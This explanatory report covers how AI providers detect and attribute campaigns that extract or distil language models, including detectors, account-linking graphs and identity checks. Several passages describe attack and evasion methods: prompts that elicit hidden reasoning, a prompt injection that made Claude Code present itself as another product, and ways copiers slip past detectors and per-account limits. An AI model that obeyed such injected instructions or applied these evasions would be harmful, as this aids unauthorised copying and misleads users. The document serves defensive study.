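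Traffic concentrated on a model's valuable abilities is a weak signal of extraction, because coding, reasoning and agentic work attract many ordinary customers as well as copiers. The government's lists of what Chinese labs extracted also include legal tasks, creative writing and customer-service dialogue, and nearly all businesses use a model for something on those lists. A mismatch between the customer's stated business and its traffic would be more informative. For example, the provider should investigate an account that is registered to a dental practice but sends only compiler problems.

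Some requests for reasoning are a more specific sign of extraction. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's prompts supplied a completed response and asked Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind it. A customer who already has the answer seldom needs that reasoning, but a lab can train a student model on it. By contrast, asking a model to think step by step is ordinary, since developers have long done it to get better answers and students want to see the working. Anthropic has built a detector for prompts that elicit reasoning to make training data.

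Attempts to make a model reveal reasoning that the provider hides have even fewer innocent explanations, though curious users and security researchers do try. OpenAI says the operators behind the July campaign obtained such reasoning without breaking its encryption or getting into a database. The provider can also act on a single request of this kind, without waiting for a pattern to build up. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, therefore treats protecting individual requests and investigating campaigns as separate parts of the company's defence.

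Grading against a rubric, which DeepSeek allegedly had Claude do, is harder to judge because many companies have a strong model grade their own chatbots' answers to check their quality. The number of answers per question may help distinguish the two uses. A lab that wants scores for reinforcement learning typically submits many attempts at the same task, whereas a company checking its product usually submits one answer per question, or two if it is comparing versions. A company that has the model grade several drafts so it can send customers the best one would still look like a lab.

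In one unusual case, according to the joint advisory, MiniMax used prompt injection (instructions planted in the model's input) to make Claude Code identify as a MiniMax product. One plausible motive is to avoid training a student model on answers that name Claude, since the student may then start calling itself Claude. Renaming the model is not wrong in itself, because thousands of shops and banks run chatbots under their own names.

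Switching quickly to each new model, as MiniMax did, can also be a signal. SecureWorld lists frequent switching between models among the behaviours in the advisory. A copier wants the best available teacher and has no product that might break when the answers change, whereas most businesses take time to test a new model before relying on it. But enthusiasts also switch on the first day, as do services that attract customers by offering the latest models.

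Ordinary testing can look like extraction. The agencies report that copiers run quality checks to detect whether a provider has started altering their answers. In the provider's logs, these checks could appear as a fixed set of questions repeated at intervals. Companies send the same kind of traffic when they rerun a benchmark after changing their settings. *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a Hacker News post by someone whose company Anthropic had allegedly accused of distillation. The poster said the company trained no models and suspected that its automated benchmarks had prompted the accusation. The story is unconfirmed. The poster is anonymous and didn't publish Anthropic's message, and Anthropic had not commented two days later.

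### PRADA, a detector from the age of image classifiers

Researchers were trying to detect extraction from query patterns before chat models became popular. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues presented the best-known early method in *PRADA* (2018). They designed it for classifiers, which take an input such as a photograph and return a class such as "stop sign". PRADA processes each client's queries in order:

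1. The client sends an image and the classifier predicts its class.
2. PRADA measures the distance from the new image to that client's earlier images with the same predicted class, and records the smallest distance.
3. It adds this number to a single list for the client, whatever the class.
4. Once the list is long enough, it tests how closely the distances follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.
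5. If the fit is worse than a preset threshold, it flags the client.

The method works because attackers at the time began with a few real pictures and generated more by shifting the pixels of earlier ones by a small, fixed amount. Many of the smallest distances between images were therefore nearly identical. A legitimate user's pictures differ from one another in many small ways, so the distances tend to scatter around a typical value.

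PRADA measures the fit with the Shapiro–Wilk statistic:

W = (a₁x₍₁₎ + … + aₙx₍ₙ₎)² / ((x₁ − x̄)² + … + (xₙ − x̄)²)

Here x₍₁₎ to x₍ₙ₎ are the distances in increasing order, x̄ is their average, and the a's are constants based on the expected ordered values of a normal sample. W is close to 1 for normal data. For example, the distances 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 give W = 0.99. If four images each lie one step from an earlier image and the fifth is a new photograph, the distances might be 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and W drops to 0.55, the lowest value possible for five numbers.

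Juuti and colleagues illustrated the difference with 200 queries to a classifier of handwritten digits and 600 to a classifier of traffic signs. In both cases, the distances between legitimate queries roughly followed a normal distribution, unlike those between the attacker's queries. They reported that PRADA detected every extraction attack known at the time, with no false positives.

Attackers can evade this fairly easily by using natural images. *D-ADD* (2025), a paper on a rival defence, argues that PRADA's assumption fits attacks that mix real and synthetic pictures, but not those that only send photographs from another collection. Its example is KnockoffNets, which can copy a digit classifier by sending it pictures of clothes. Because these pictures all come from one natural source, the distances between them can look as normal as those between a legitimate user's queries.

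Spreading the queries over several accounts also defeats PRADA, since it keeps a separate list for each client. If an attacker sends a photograph from one account and the shifted copy from another, PRADA never measures the distance between them. An account that sends only a few queries may not be tested at all.

PRADA is harder to apply to chat models because they return a paragraph rather than one of ten classes, which leaves no obvious way to group the queries. One person may ask about tax, then a recipe, then a Python error, and the distances between those prompts needn't form a bell curve. Legitimate prompts built from a template can also form the same tight clusters as the shifted images. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tested PRADA in its original form on text queries and found that it flagged legitimate streams slightly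 more often than attackers' streams (51.6% versus 49.0%).

### A detector for language-model traffic

Liu and colleagues propose judging a whole window of traffic at once. Their detector converts each query to an embedding and then compares the window with a reference sample of past legitimate queries, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD² = (average similarity within the window) + (average similarity within the reference) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

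Similarity here is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 for distant ones. Suppose queries in the reference have an average similarity of 0.30 to each other. A window of the same kind of traffic would score about 0.30 + 0.30 − 0.60 = 0. A narrow window, whose queries average 0.70 similarity to each other but 0.25 to the reference, would score 0.70 + 0.30 − 0.50 = 0.50.

The detector sets its alarm threshold by comparing many pairs of legitimate samples and taking the score that 95% of the pairs stay below. It needs no examples of attacks, which is useful because a provider can't know what the next copier's prompts will look like.

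The researchers tested MMD on fourteen pairings of attack queries with normal ones, drawn from four published extraction methods. The attack queries included medical questions, reading-comprehension prompts and text derived from Wikipedia. The normal queries included real chatbot conversations about medicine, film reviews and news articles. Each window held 1,500 queries, and the attacker's share varied from 5% to 100%. They also adapted six older methods to the same test, and the table gives the results for MMD and five of these.

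| Method | What it scores | False positive rate | Detected at 5% attack traffic | At 10% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | Difference between whole samples | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis | Distance of each query from normal traffic | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 100% |
| SEAT | Pairs of very similar queries | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 100% |
| DATE | How unusual each text is | 12.5% | 39.7% | 56.7% | 99.3% |
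| CAP | How much ground the queries cover | 16.8% | 26.4% | 34.8% | 95.4% |
| PRADA, adapted | Smallest distances between queries | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 77.8% |

CAP, also from 2026, was designed to distort a suspected copier's answers, and this test doesn't measure how well it does that. Mahalanobis caught more of the most diluted attacks than MMD did, but it also flagged one in seven legitimate windows.

 

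MMD did well in these tests, but its false positive rate of 0.3% is weak evidence of how often it would flag real customers. In each of the fourteen pairings, the researchers took the reference queries and the legitimate test queries from the same pool, so film reviews, for instance, were compared with other film reviews. A company like Anthropic has customers of every kind, and almost any specialised business differs from the average of all the others. If the reference were a sample of all customers' traffic, MMD could well flag the contract tool, because all its requests contain contracts.

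Comparing each account with its own past instead requires a history from before any copying began. A new account has no history, and an account that has copied since its first day will closely match its own. Liu and colleagues tested a related problem by mixing attack queries into the reference sample. With 1% contamination, the detector still caught 88.6% of the windows in which one-tenth of the traffic was attack queries. With 10% contamination, it caught none of them and flagged 93.9% of the clean windows, because clean traffic now differed from the reference sample.

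The detector also needs a lot of queries. On five of the pairings, it caught 93.6% of attacks that made up a tenth of the traffic when it used windows of 1,500 queries, but only 4.8% with windows of 100. Moonshot's accounts sent five or six requests a day in the period Anthropic gives figures for. At that rate, one account would take about nine months to fill a window of 1,500, so the provider would have to combine traffic from many accounts.

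A copier who knows about the detector can choose queries that resemble normal traffic. In a test attack on a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative, one version of this disguise cut detection from 84% to 70% and another cut it to 78% when attack queries made up 5% of the traffic. At 10% or more, the detector still caught every window. The disguise also cut the copy's accuracy from 76.4% to about 67%. Guessing would get roughly half the reviews right, so the copy lost about a third of its advantage over guessing.

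That is encouraging, but film reviews are a small and easy test. The researchers acknowledge that a stronger attacker might paraphrase queries or choose from a larger pool without losing as much. They also didn't test long conversations, tool use or live API traffic, where the 2026 campaigns took place. Their detector uses only the query text, but a provider could add times, account details and usage limits from its logs.

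### Two accounts with the same volume

Prompt structure can separate accounts that look identical by every other measure. In an invented example, one account belongs to an online shop that uses a model to answer customers' messages, and the other belongs to a copier collecting solutions to programming exercises. Each sends 2,400 requests a day at a steady rate, to the same model, with the same average number of tokens. Each account is six months old and uses one network address.

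A check for templates would flag both accounts, since 95% of each one's prompts start with the same instructions. So the provider removes the instructions and sorts the remaining text by topic. Half of the shop's messages are about deliveries, a quarter about refunds, an eighth about sizes, and a sixteenth each about payments and lost passwords. The copier's exercises cover 48 programming topics, with exactly 50 requests on each.

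Entropy turns this difference into a number. If pᵢ is the share of requests on topic i, then

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

and 2^H is the effective number of topics, meaning the number of equally popular topics that would give the same spread. For the shop, H = 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.875, which gives 3.7 effective topics. For the copier, the result is 48.

| Measure | Online shop | Copier |
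|---|---|---|
| Requests per day | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Prompts with the same instructions | 95% | 95% |
| Effective number of topics | 3.7 | 48 |
| Remaining text that nearly repeats an earlier request | 35% | 1% |

The last row shows more repetition in the shop's traffic than in the copier's, even though repetition is supposed to be a sign of extraction. The shop's customers keep asking where their parcels are, while the copier has removed duplicates to avoid paying for the same answer twice. A detector that only counted near-duplicates in the remaining text would flag the shop.

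The copier's even coverage and lack of repeats would justify reviewing the account but not banning it, because a publisher preparing a workbook with 50 exercises in each of 48 chapters could produce the same numbers. To tell the two apart, the provider would need to know who the customer is and what it does with the answers.

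## How are many accounts recognised as one campaign?

A copying campaign can send millions of requests a day without any one account standing out. To find it, the provider has to work out which accounts belong together and then judge their traffic as a whole.

### Why limits per account fail

Dividing each campaign's volume by its number of accounts gives very different loads.

| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Days | Requests per account per day |
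|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, June 2026 | Over 3 million | 273 | 10 | About 1,100 |
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 | About 850 |
| Moonshot, relaying Kimi users | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | Under 6 |
| Prompts OpenAI flagged, July 24–25 | 16,000 | 4,000 | 2 | 2 |

The Zhipu figure assumes that all its traffic went through the 273 accounts Anthropic counted.

To stop the Moonshot accounts, a provider would need a limit of about five requests a day, which a student can use up on one homework problem. A higher limit mainly changes how many accounts the operator needs:

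accounts needed = requests wanted per day / daily limit per account

Sending 3 million requests a day takes 3,000 accounts if each is limited to 1,000 requests a day, and 20,000 if each is limited to 150. Anthropic found a proxy network of over 20,000 accounts, which could send that many requests within the lower limit. A programmer's coding agent might reach that limit in a morning.

Limits make copying more expensive because every extra account needs an email address, a means of payment and a network connection. An operator who reuses any of these leaves evidence linking the accounts. Moonshot's 5,380 accounts form about 14.5 million pairs, and the provider only has to find shared details in some of them.

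In early November 2026, OpenAI began to limit how many paid accounts can share a device or payment card, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026). The limit makes devices and cards harder to reuse, but an operator who buys more cards to stay under it also leaves OpenAI fewer shared cards for linking the accounts.

### Accounts as a graph

In mathematics, a graph is a set of points (nodes) with lines (edges) between some of them. Here each account is a node, and an edge joins two accounts that share evidence of a common operator. A provider could build and use such a graph as follows:

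1. For each kind of evidence, list the accounts that have the same value, such as the same card. This avoids comparing every pair, which for a million accounts would take 500 billion comparisons.
2. Give each match a weight that depends on how rarely unrelated accounts match in that way.
3. Draw an edge where the combined weight passes a threshold.
4. Treat accounts that connect through a chain of edges as one group.
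5. Pool the group's requests and test them for extraction.

OpenAI and Anthropic describe their systems only in outline. OpenAI looks for connections in the features of requests and accounts and acts against the whole group if it finds a violation, according to *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

Pooling queries across accounts gives detectors enough data when each account sends too few to analyse alone. One Moonshot account would take about nine months to fill the 1,500-query window that Liu and colleagues used, but all 5,380 accounts together would fill it every 72 minutes. However, Kimi's customers wrote those requests for their own purposes, so even the pooled traffic might look fairly normal.

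The weights in step 2 come from the rule for updating odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of a match within one campaign / chance of a match between unrelated accounts)

Suppose a provider has a million accounts and 5,000 of them belong to one campaign. The chance that two random accounts both belong to it is about 1 in 40,000. Suppose also that 2% of pairs within the campaign share a network address, compared with 0.002% of other pairs. A shared address is 1,000 times as likely within the campaign, but it raises the odds that both accounts belong to it to only about 1 to 40. A provider that linked accounts on a shared address alone would be wrong about 40 times out of 41.

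Suppose the two accounts also use the same unpublished prompt template, and that this match is 5,000 times more likely between accounts in the same campaign than between unrelated accounts. If the two matches are independent, the odds become 125 to 1 in favour of a link.

### A shared office and an honest reseller

Six accounts use the network of one office building. Four belong to a translation agency, a law firm, a games studio and a tax adviser. The other two belong to someone copying the model, who rents a desk there. If a shared IP address is enough to link accounts, all six form one group, and banning the group cuts off four honest customers.

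With the weights above, a shared address alone never passes the threshold. The provider joins only the copier's two accounts, because they also share a template. The address of a very busy building should get even less weight than in the example, because so many unrelated accounts share it.

A false edge does more damage in a graph than in a comparison of two accounts. If the provider wrongly links the tax adviser to one of the copier's 3,000 connected accounts, the adviser is grouped with all 3,000 fraudulent accounts. Requiring two different kinds of evidence for each edge makes this less likely.

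Two kinds of evidence aren't always enough. A web agency might run chatbots for 30 dental practices, with a separate account for each practice. It pays for all the accounts with one card and runs the same software and template on one server. If a shared card is 10,000 times likelier within a campaign, multiplying all three matches wrongly gives odds of 1.25 million to 1 that any two of these accounts belong to the copying campaign.

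The arithmetic fails because the matches aren't independent. The card, address and template all match because the agency set up the accounts. The provider would be right that one business runs all thirty accounts but wrong about their purpose, since the requests come from patients who want to move their appointments. The provider therefore needs one score for whether accounts belong together and another for whether the group is copying the model.

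### What each kind of evidence is worth

Shared payment details are among the better evidence that accounts are linked, since strangers rarely use the same card. They helped expose DeepSeek's accounts in the campaign that Anthropic disclosed in February. Virtual cards weaken this evidence by giving every account a different number, although the first digits still identify the issuer. If many new accounts suddenly appear with cards from one small issuer, they are worth investigating. When a card or API key is stolen, the payment details identify the victim.

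How strongly a shared network address links accounts to one campaign depends on who else uses it. Mobile operators put many customers behind one address, and a residential proxy uses the connection of a household that may have its own account with the API provider. The address of a server that carries only one campaign's traffic is much more informative. Anthropic found that the fake dating-app network sent its API traffic through one proxy address in the United States.

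Request metadata can reveal what program is sending the accounts' requests, for example through an unusual order of fields or an outdated software version. A match is nearly worthless when the software is popular. Many transfer stations run the same free forwarding software, so matching accounts by its fingerprint could group together competing businesses that have never dealt with each other. Metadata is most useful when someone makes a mistake, such as leaving an employee's name in a project title.

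Timing can reveal that software is distributing work across accounts. Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic, and concluded that the lab was probably balancing the load between them to get more requests through and avoid detection. A provider can compare how two accounts' hourly volumes rise and fall, but it has to subtract the ordinary daily cycle first, because unrelated accounts in the same time zone also tend to be busy at the same hours. The comparison also misses accounts that take turns, since one's volume falls as the other's rises. Those accounts can be linked by their combined volume, which stays steady.

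An identical prompt template can connect thousands of accounts. Alibaba's system inserted the same instruction into every request to make Claude write out its reasoning. If nobody has published an instruction like this, its presence in several accounts is strong evidence that they are linked. But popular coding tools send the same long instructions for all their users, so a provider should discount any template that appears in many unrelated accounts.

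Templates can also connect a campaign to earlier tests. One lab tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning, and then used the successful techniques in a larger attack. Anthropic doesn't say whether it linked accounts this way, but a provider that had kept the test requests could search later traffic for the techniques that worked.

Bans also produce evidence, because the operator has to move its traffic elsewhere. If banned accounts were sending 100,000 requests an hour and another set of accounts gains about 90,000 an hour soon afterwards, with the same templates, the two sets very probably serve the same operator. The provider chose when to ban, so the timing is unlikely to be a coincidence unless something else happened at the same time, such as a model release. However, a proxy's ordinary customers move to the new accounts too,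 so this evidence identifies the network that carries the traffic but doesn't by itself prove that a particular request was meant to copy the model.

### Hydra clusters

Anthropic calls large proxy networks "hydra clusters" because new accounts replace banned ones, as the Hydra of Greek myth regrew its heads. The White House's April memo described "tens of thousands of proxy accounts", according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

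These networks mix extraction with ordinary requests, so the provider has to group the requests as well as the accounts. Suppose a network has 20,000 accounts that each send 100 requests a day, five of them from a copier. The network's combined traffic is 95% ordinary, the same as each account's. If the provider collects every request on the network that uses the copier's template, it finds 100,000 a day, compared with five from any single account.

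Sorting requests this way also helps when several labs share accounts, as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Xiaomi did. The provider can attribute each stream of similar requests separately instead of assigning the whole account to one lab.

### Acting against the whole organisation

Anthropic says it tries to attribute suspicious proxy traffic to an organisation so that it can act against the whole operation instead of banning accounts one by one. Gradual bans give the operator time to replace lost accounts. If an operator has 5,000 accounts and can open 200 a day, banning 200 a day never reduces the pool, but after a ban on all 5,000 at once the operator needs 25 days to rebuild. Gradual bans also let the operator compare surviving accounts with banned ones and learn what to change.

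The benefit is much smaller if the operator has a spare pool of accounts, as Alibaba did. A provider therefore has reason to look for other pools before it acts, even though the copying continues in the meantime. In the dating-app case, Anthropic banned a group of throwaway organisations along with accounts belonging to the operator's employees.

OpenAI also acts against groups. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and that the number rose sharply over the summer of 2026. Outsiders can't tell from these figures how many campaigns the accounts belonged to or how many were banned by mistake.

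Mistakes at this scale can affect many people. On November 8, ChatGPT users reported a wave of bans. 机器之心 found that shared, resold and relayed accounts were among the worst hit, but some people said they had lost accounts that only they used. 新浪网's *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026) reported that subscribers who paid $200 a month also lost access, some without notice. These reports come from users, and resellers have a reason to claim innocence. The link between the bans and distillation is also partly guesswork.

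Naming the organisation behind a group takes further evidence, but a single mistake by its operators can provide it. If one account's metadata identifies a lab's employee, the graph may connect that employee to thousands of accounts. The connection weakens with each step, though. If three edges separate the employee from another account and each is 95% reliable, the chain is about 86% reliable (0.95³). Evidence from several parts of the group supports the attribution better than one employee's name and a long chain.

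### What the provider can't see

Cloud platforms and aggregators leave gaps in the graph. A company that buys Claude through a cloud platform contracts with and pays the cloud company, so Anthropic may lack the details that would connect it to other accounts. An aggregator can hide even more, because 10,000 people who reach a model through its account appear in the graph as one node. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that copiers switch automatically between routes when a provider blocks them. If a provider monitors only its own API, a copier who moves to a cloud platform will seem to have stopped.

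An aggregator could send a pseudonymous ID with each request, so that the provider can tell the aggregator's customers apart without learning their names. This works only if the aggregator is honest, because a proxy that profits from copiers can invent the IDs. OpenAI's usage policies now require services that give third parties direct access to its models to be reviewed and approved first. Companies that build a model into a feature of their own app are exempt. The rule gives OpenAI a known business to question, though an unlicensed transfer station is unlikely to apply for approval.

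Some customers, such as hospitals and law firms, have good reasons to want zero data retention agreements, under which the provider doesn't keep their prompts and answers. Anthropic reports that researchers linked to states it considers adversaries have abused such agreements, and argues that finding misuse requires keeping some data. Its investigation concerned biological research, but the problem is the same for extraction. Under these agreements, a provider can still check each request as it arrives and link accounts by payment or timing, but it can't search old prompts for a newly discovered template.

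A campaign may be spread across several providers, so that none of them has all of it in its logs. When Zhipu was collecting solutions to hacking challenges, it used another American company's model to produce the answers and Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. The dating-app operators similarly used Claude for conversations and other companies' models for photographs and short replies.

### Sharing indicators

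An indicator is a piece of evidence, such as a network address or payment detail, that helps others recognise the same operator. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI labs, cloud providers and authorities. OpenAI also shares clues with other AI companies, and it gave information about the July campaign to groups including the Frontier Model Forum, according to Johnson.

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI ask model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators to compare activity so that they can find campaigns spread across them. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan had already called for an information-sharing and analysis centre, which would partly deal with distillation, according to The Slop's *ai rivals unite against chinese model theft*. Competitors in banking and other industries already use such centres to exchange warnings about attacks.

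Companies decide what to share based on who can use it. Anthropic published some of its evidence from the dating-app case, including app package names. It gave details about the operators' app-store identities only to Apple and Google, which could act on them, and told other AI labs how the operators had used their models.

Techniques can be more useful to share than IP addresses because they take longer to go out of date. OpenAI told Johnson that the weakness behind the July campaign also exists in other companies' models, and Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek used a similar technique against Claude. A residential IP address may be back in ordinary use within days, so a shared list of addresses needs dates and an expiry rule.

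Companies can compare some indicators without revealing their customers. One method is to put each value through a hash function, which turns it into a scrambled code, and look for matching codes. An ordinary hash gives little protection to IPv4 network addresses, because there are only about 4.3 billion of them and a computer can hash them all within minutes, then look up any code on the list. Adding a secret key to the hash stops outsiders from doing this, but the companies that hold the key still can, unless they use a more elaborate protocol that reveals only the matches.

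Shared indicators can also make weak evidence look strong. Suppose one lab adds an address to a shared list on a hunch, and a second lab bans an account because it used that address. If the first lab then treats the ban as confirmation, the two labs appear to agree independently, although both relied on the same hunch. Labs should therefore record where each shared entry came from and what kind of evidence supports it.

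Privacy law limits what companies can exchange. In the European Union, network addresses and payment details usually count as personal data. Fraud prevention is a legitimate reason to process them, but companies may process only what they need. Sharing a template's fingerprint raises fewer problems than sharing the prompts themselves, which may contain a bystander's medical history or passwords. This matters particularly for relayed traffic, because the people who wrote those requests may never have heard of the provider.

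American law protects some of this sharing. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempted companies from antitrust law when they exchanged indicators of cyber threats for security purposes, and required them to remove personal information unrelated to the threat. But its definition of a threat excluded conduct that only violates consumer terms of service. Using stolen keys presumably counts as a threat, but a subscriber training a rival model on the answers might not. The protections lapsed in October 2025 before Congress revived them for a limited period, so a company has to check that they are still in force.

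The Slop reports that AI companies are unsure what antitrust guidance allows them to share and would like the government to clarify it. Telling a competitor that an address belongs to a fraud network is probably easy to defend. Agreeing with competitors on which customers to refuse is riskier, because joint boycotts draw scrutiny under antitrust law. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI recommends that developers align their enforcement standards with their partners. This would make it harder for a banned operator to move to a more lenient company, but it is closer to the kind of agreement that antitrust authorities might question.

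## How is extraction told apart from legitimate heavy use?

Whether heavy API use counts as extraction depends on what the customer does with the answers, which the provider usually can't see. A developer who asked on OpenAI's forum *Where is the line between heavy API usage and systematic model extraction?* suggested that intent is almost impossible to prove. Providers therefore need evidence from outside the traffic, such as the customer's identity, contract and explanation.

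### Honest traffic that resembles copying

A benchmark run puts a fixed set of test questions to a model and scores the answers. It can involve many requests but few different questions. A company that asks 3,000 questions five times under each of four settings makes 60,000 requests. A copier making 60,000 requests for training examples would want nearly 60,000 different questions. The provider can also compare the questions with published benchmarks, but that doesn't work for a private test set. A lab doing reinforcement learning also repeats its questions, so the customer may have to show its testing code or its scores.

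Synthetic data, meaning examples written by a model, is harder to judge because both legitimate customers and copiers generate it. A legitimate customer might want invented insurance claims for testing new software, while a copier wants a training set. Both would use a program to vary their prompts and cover the subject evenly, so the provider has to find out how the data will be used. A customer testing software can show the software, and a customer training a model can say what the model does and who will use it.

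When distillation is permitted, the provider sometimes already has proof of that. If the customer uses the provider's own fine-tuning service, the provider can compare the answers it sold with the training file the customer uploads. For models with downloadable weights, the licence is the evidence. Under Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, a model trained to imitate the outputs of Gemma, Google's family of downloadable models, is a "Model Derivative" and is covered by the licence. A cloud company hosting Gemma could therefore see typical distillation traffic from a customer who is complying with the licence.

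Coding agents send heavy, automated traffic, but each request depends on the one before. If the model edits a file, the edited file or the resulting error tends to appear in the next request. When a lab replays sessions recorded with its own model, as Anthropic says Xiaomi did, the conversation history may contain answers that Claude never gave. A provider that kept fingerprints of its answers could check for this. But the check could also flag programmers who switch models halfway through a job, and it would miss requests that a lab relays live from its own customers.

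Batch labelling means having a model sort many items into categories. Labelling a million product reviews as positive or negative produces roughly a million tokens, while a million worked solutions of 1,000 tokens each come to a billion. One-word labels teach a student model little about writing or reasoning, so answer length distinguishes most labelling from most extraction. Answer length doesn't help when the model is used for grading, because a lab can use one-word scores for reinforcement learning. In that case, the provider should check whether the items being scored are business records or another model's answers.

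Academic researchers may send thousands of odd prompts, including attempts to get around safeguards. Their university can confirm the project, the budget and any ethics approval, and many researchers publish their prompts afterwards. A university email address is weaker evidence of legitimate use, since AI companies also work with universities.

Lawful resellers and proxy services both bring in many unrelated customers, but a lawful reseller has the provider's agreement. OpenAI's business contract allows orders through resellers, and Carahsoft, which sells technology to the US government, hosts a copy of OpenAI's agreement on its site. Customers who buy this way accept OpenAI's terms themselves. OpenAI forbids customers from leasing out their accounts or buying and selling API keys, which is how many proxies operate.

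### What the contracts forbid

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid customers from using their services to train competing models. The table compares OpenAI's business agreement, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main restriction | No using output to develop AI models "that compete with OpenAI's products and services" | No access "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" | No using the services to "develop models that compete with the Services" |
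| Exceptions in the clause | Private classifiers and embeddings; fine-tuning OpenAI's own models through its services | Uses that Anthropic expressly approves | None |
| Copying the model itself | Forbidden as reverse engineering, which includes "model extraction or stealing attacks" | No reverse engineering or duplicating the services | No extracting or replicating any component, including models |

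The OpenAI wording comes from the May 2025 version of its terms. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, dates the current version to January 1, 2026. ConductAtlas's 2026 summary of Google's terms still includes the bans on competing models and on replication.

Under OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts, customers own the outputs but face limits on how they may use them. Suppose two companies each have an OpenAI model sort the same 200,000 customer emails into categories such as complaints and refund requests, then train a small classifier on the labels. The first company uses its classifier only for its own inbox, which OpenAI's exception allows. The second sells its classifier to other businesses, so it loses the exception and is in breach if the product competes with OpenAI's. OpenAI received the same requests from both companies. If the first company started selling its classifier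 a year later, any breach would begin long after its last request.

The clauses also leave "competing" undefined. Anthropic invites customers to build products on Claude and sells its own coding tool, so a coding assistant that runs on Claude is an intended use and arguably a competing product. Anthropic presumably doesn't mean to ban such assistants, but customers can't tell from the clauses alone where the limit is.

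Contract terms sometimes make traffic easier to interpret. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which cover consumer services such as ChatGPT, forbid automatically or programmatically extracting output. A script that collects thousands of answers through a personal subscription breaks that rule whatever its purpose, but running the same script through the API is ordinary use.

### Why most flags can be wrong

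Even an accurate detector makes many mistakes when it searches for something rare. Suppose that a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, 500 of which are extracting. Its detector catches 95% of the extractors and has a false positive rate of 0.1%, meaning that it wrongly flags one innocent account in a thousand. (These are assumed figures, not measurements of any company's detector.)

The detector flags 0.95 × 500 = 475 extractors. It also flags 0.001 × 999,500, or about 1,000 innocent accounts. The share of flags that are right is

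475 / (475 + 1,000) = 32%

If the provider banned every flagged account, two out of three bans would hit innocent customers.

A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. If it confirms 90% of the extractors it examines and wrongly confirms 2% of the innocent accounts, about 428 extractors and 20 innocent accounts remain flagged. But if the second check also uses the prompts and flags the same kinds of benchmark runs and synthetic data jobs that the detector wrongly flagged, it might confirm 40% of the innocent accounts.

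| Method | Extractors flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 475 | About 1,000 | 32% |
| With an independent second check | About 428 | About 20 | 96% |
| With a second check that shares the detector's mistakes | About 428 | About 400 | 52% |

Payment records or business documents make a better second check than another analysis of the same prompts, because an honest company's benchmark could look like extraction in both analyses but wouldn't make its tax registration look false. The second check improves accuracy, but the provider then misses 72 extractors instead of 25. It can reduce that number by continuing to watch the accounts that only the detector flagged.

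The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common extraction is. With 5,000 extractors among the million accounts, 83% of the flags from the detector alone would be correct, and with 50, less than 5% would be. Because the provider doesn't know the true number of extractors, it has to thoroughly investigate a random sample of flagged accounts to learn how often its flags are correct.

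The false positive rate for heavy users can be much higher than the average, because most accounts send too little traffic for any detector to suspect them. If all 1,000 mistakes fell on 20,000 legitimate heavy users, the rate for that group would be 5%. These users are likely to be among the provider's most valuable customers. Running the detector every week increases the number of innocent accounts flagged, unless it keeps flagging the same ones. If each week's mistakes were independent, about 50,000 innocent accounts would be flagged at least once in a year.

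### Identity and business checks

OpenAI checks both organisations and individuals. It may ask an organisation for registration documents, a tax number and a description of the intended use, and may compare them with official records and screen the organisation for risk. An individual needs an original government ID from a supported country, a device that can photograph it and, if OpenAI asks, a selfie.

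OpenAI introduced identity checks in 2025 for developers who wanted its most advanced models. Singh reported in Business Standard that April that one ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days and that not every organisation would qualify. An operator would therefore need 5,000 people's documents to verify 5,000 organisations at once, or about 1,250 people's documents to verify them over a year. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* suggests that OpenAI wanted to block malicious developers and tie each developer to a single organisation.

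Anthropic can require verification when it detects signs of abuse, such as resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. Most customers therefore avoid a check, but legitimate customers flagged by mistake also have to prove their identity. Anthropic's commercial terms require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and their use of the service.

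An identity check establishes that a real person is willing to vouch for an account, but not who runs the account or what happens to the answers. In a forum thread titled *To verify an organization account appears to be as good as impossible*, a user whose own check had failed said that his wife then verified the organisation with her ID. That was probably harmless, but someone extracting a model could also find an eligible person to pass the check for them.

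Honest people also fail identity verification. In *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, a developer reported being rejected on the first attempt, although the profile matched the ID and the process had seemed to succeed. In *Organization could not be verified*, one user reported trying twice with a valid ID that had an old photograph, and could not try again. Another said they passed after OpenAI reset the case and a second account did the verification. These are individual complaints, and people who pass have little reason to post, so it's unclear from these threads how often the checks fail.

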